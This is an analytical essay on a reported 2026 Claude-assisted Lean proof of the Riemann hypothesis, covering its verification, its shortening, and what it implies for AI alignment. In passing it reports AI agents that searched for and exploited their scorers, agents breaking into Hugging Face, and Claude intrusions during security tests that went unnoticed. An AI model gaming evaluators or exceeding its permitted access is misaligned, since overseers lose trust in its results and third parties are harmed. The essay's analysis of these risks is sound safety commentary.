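Much less is public about the AI system and the computation it used. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge used an internal version of Claude, but Anthropic declined to comment to the press, and the amount of computation does not seem to be public. For comparison, Business Today's *Anthropic's Claude AI takes on 167 year old maths mystery* cites a Guardian report that OpenAI's September work on the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, cost $15 million and used 10,000 AI systems.

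It also isn't clear how Claude used Lean during the search. If it wrote the whole library in those 45 days, it averaged about 386,000 lines a day, more than anyone could read, so Lean must have been the only check on most of it. But Alpöge describes the decisive ideas as mathematical suggestions, and Lean may have mattered mainly afterwards, for filling in and certifying the details. AlphaProof, by contrast, ran Lean at every step of its search. So the proof may be weaker evidence about scaling search against a checker than one would expect from its 17 million lines.

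An earlier attempt shows more clearly what Claude does unsupervised. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a partial result. Anthropic's *How the one-half result was found* (2026) is the transcript of one sub-agent from that attempt, a copy of Claude that took its instructions from another copy, not a person. It worked for three and a half hours, made 53 tool calls and never used the network. It found that the idea in its instructions didn't work, then used the same mathematical object in a different way and claimed a result by a method nobody had suggested.

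The model showed initiative and stayed within mathematics. Some of OpenAI's hacking agents also changed plans when blocked, but they searched for the scorer. The comparison is only suggestive, because Anthropic chose which transcript to annotate and the transcript omits the model's reasoning.

### How the check took one day

The organisations behind Lean and Mathlib certified the statement and the proof on 21 November. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran several independent checkers on an inert export of the proof. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an incorrect proof. This answers most of the worries raised by the year's kernel bugs.

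Andrew Sutherland, the MIT number theorist who had said he wouldn't want to meet an AI capable of this proof, spent the following weekend checking the proof's files. He confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's definition of the hypothesis and used only Lean's three standard axioms. One independent checker accepted the exported proof in about 28 minutes, and another, con-leche, took three minutes and 15 seconds. Rechecking the proof to an ordinary standard of certainty therefore took little computing time, whereas Bostrom's hypothetical machine never has enough computers to recheck its work.

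Understanding the proof takes longer. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge said a written version ran to more than 250,000 pages, then admitted three days later that the figure was a joke. The Lean code really was long, but much of it was unnecessary. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a version with about 76,000 lines, which also passed the checkers.

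According to ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%*, Claude wrote all the Lean in the short version, while staff gave direction and advice. Outsiders had tried deleting code that the final theorems didn't use, but this would have removed only about 8%. Sernau instead expanded the definitions into one long, flat argument, simplified it across the old file boundaries and repackaged it. Some parts needed new arguments. The kernel accepts any valid proof, however long, so a search that only has to pass its check is under little pressure to produce short ones.

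### Why no catastrophe is weak evidence

Snider (2026), in *Riemann is Good News For Alignment*, argues that the result should reassure us because Claude became a superhuman mathematician without developing broad desires to do things in the world. Snider writes that Claude could have declared the problem too hard or broken into a university's computers to look for someone else's solution, but it did neither, and Alpöge quietly posted a PDF on a Friday.

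The proof counts against the common assumption that any machine able to prove the Riemann hypothesis would already be out of control, since people evidently worked with one for six weeks and got a theorem. I think Snider gives too much weight to the lack of reported problems with the Riemann work, though. When Claude broke into real companies during its security tests, the two that Anthropic had reached by July hadn't noticed. An independent review of Claude's actions would be much stronger evidence, but none seems to be public.

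The circumstances were also favourable. Anthropic supplied Claude with hardware, which the machine in the story lacks, and the hypothesis had a proof that Claude could reach. By contrast, the tasks that OpenAI's agents discussed while planning their attack were overwhelmingly ones that no model had ever solved. A more informative test would give Claude a famous conjecture that is false as stated, a large budget and no person to consult, and then observe what it does in the fifth week.

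The proof also doesn't refute Bostrom, because his conclusion applies to a machine that cares about practically nothing except its goal. Nothing suggests that Claude cared about the proof that way.

### Yudkowsky's canary

Yudkowsky draws the opposite lesson. In a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces, he calls the hypothesis the one mathematical result people had named in advance as a warning of dangerously advanced AI. He compares the news to a private company announcing that it has a million tons of 15% enriched uranium, which isn't weapons-grade, but the same process might produce something that is.

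Part of his argument is about selection. When an AI company announces that its model has solved some open problems, it may have tried thousands and kept the easy ones. In August, the AI critic Gary Marcus had objected in *Two critical updates re* that OpenAI reported its successes without saying how many problems it had tried. The Riemann hypothesis is much less open to this objection, because mathematicians had singled it out long before anyone knew which problems would suit AI.

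Forecasters didn't expect the proof so soon. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date was in the 2040s in July and still 2035 a week before the announcement. Terence Tao had recently speculated about 2050. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, a panel of expert forecasters gave only a 10% chance that another Millennium problem, one of the famous problems with a $1 million prize, would be solved by the end of the year. These errors suggest that we might get little warning of other abilities, though they don't make the model more dangerous.

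The larger claim is that the methods should carry over to anything that can be definitely tested, including making AI better at making AI. This depends on how definite the tests are. Some AI research has clear measurements, such as how fast a program runs, but its evaluators look more like the one that Sakana AI's GPU programs exploited than like Lean's kernel. Heavy search on AI research should therefore produce real improvements mixed with exploits. That would slow the process Yudkowsky fears, but it would also give the models a lot of practice at cheating.

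Understanding AI describes the opposite possibility, that the intelligence behind the proof doesn't extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and code. Models might solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding. This fits the evidence that training reasoning models on checkable answers helped most on tasks similar to the training tasks.

The ability could stay quite narrow and still cover the things that matter most for safety. Hacking, for example, is done in code, and a program can check whether an attack worked. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face four months before the Riemann proof, and they could have done so without being able to do tasks like planning a wedding. One reader asked Snider how research differs from real-world autonomy. The question is fair, because in the August attempt one copy of Claude was already assigning work to another,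 which was using tools.

Alpöge's steering complicates both readings. He chose which ideas to combine and where to try them, which may be the most strategic decision in a project like this. Claude's failure in August, before this collaboration began, is weak evidence that his guidance mattered. But the model, the budget and the available ideas may all have changed by November, so the two attempts aren't a controlled comparison. A better test would be to give the November model another major problem with no mathematician in charge.

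### General models overtake the specialists

In 2024 the leading example of AI proving hard theorems in Lean was AlphaProof, which did little else. The most striking results of 2026 came from general language models. In May an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a step toward the full Riemann hypothesis, with a 199-page explanation that the AI had written. Hindustan Times quotes the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating, who never expected to see the quasi-Riemann hypothesis proved in his lifetime and found the proof of the full hypothesis several orders of magnitude more shocking. Understanding AI counted 706 significant results that OpenAI released that month, including the quasi-Riemann proof.

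The makeup of the Riemann library may explain why general models have pulled ahead. According to ITHome, only 6.6% of the library is the final argument. The rest builds the tools, including whole theories that Mathlib lacked. AlphaProof starts from a finished formal statement and proposes tactics, so it cannot identify when a new theory is worth building. A general model can discuss an idea in ordinary mathematical language, write the missing definitions and then formalise the proof.

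Rebuilding the proof may not need a large budget once someone has found the approach. One outsider told ITHome's readers that he had rebuilt about 70% of it, in 35,000 lines, using a single agent on a $100 ChatGPT plan when Anthropic's short version came out.

Specialist companies such as Axiom Math, which trains its own mathematical models, still compete. Mehta reports in *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics* that Axiom's agents turned the Stacks Project, a reference work of roughly 7,654 pages, into about 16 million lines of Lean. On 29 November Axiom announced an extension of Alpöge's method to further zeta functions. An outside check confirmed that the code compiles, but the proof assumes three external results as axioms, and reviewers still have to confirm that these match the published theorems.

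Axiom's system is also very different from AlphaProof's isolated network. The company gave its agents a loose structure, and they found their own tasks and worked in parallel. Specialising in mathematics no longer guarantees that people choose every problem a prover works on, which was one reason the older designs were easy to trust.

### When the correct answer is the hazard

A searcher with no agency can still produce something dangerous, such as a correct proof that an attack on an encryption method works. In principle, a prover with no knowledge of encryption could find that proof if someone supplied the statement. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #197* that three US agencies issued a joint statement at the start of December on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Companies including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI joined the government in urging a rapid move to encryption that can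 withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz expects AI to crack things in ways that people hadn't considered. Even if the searcher is harmless, someone has to decide which statements to give it and who may read the proofs, and a kernel can't help with either decision.
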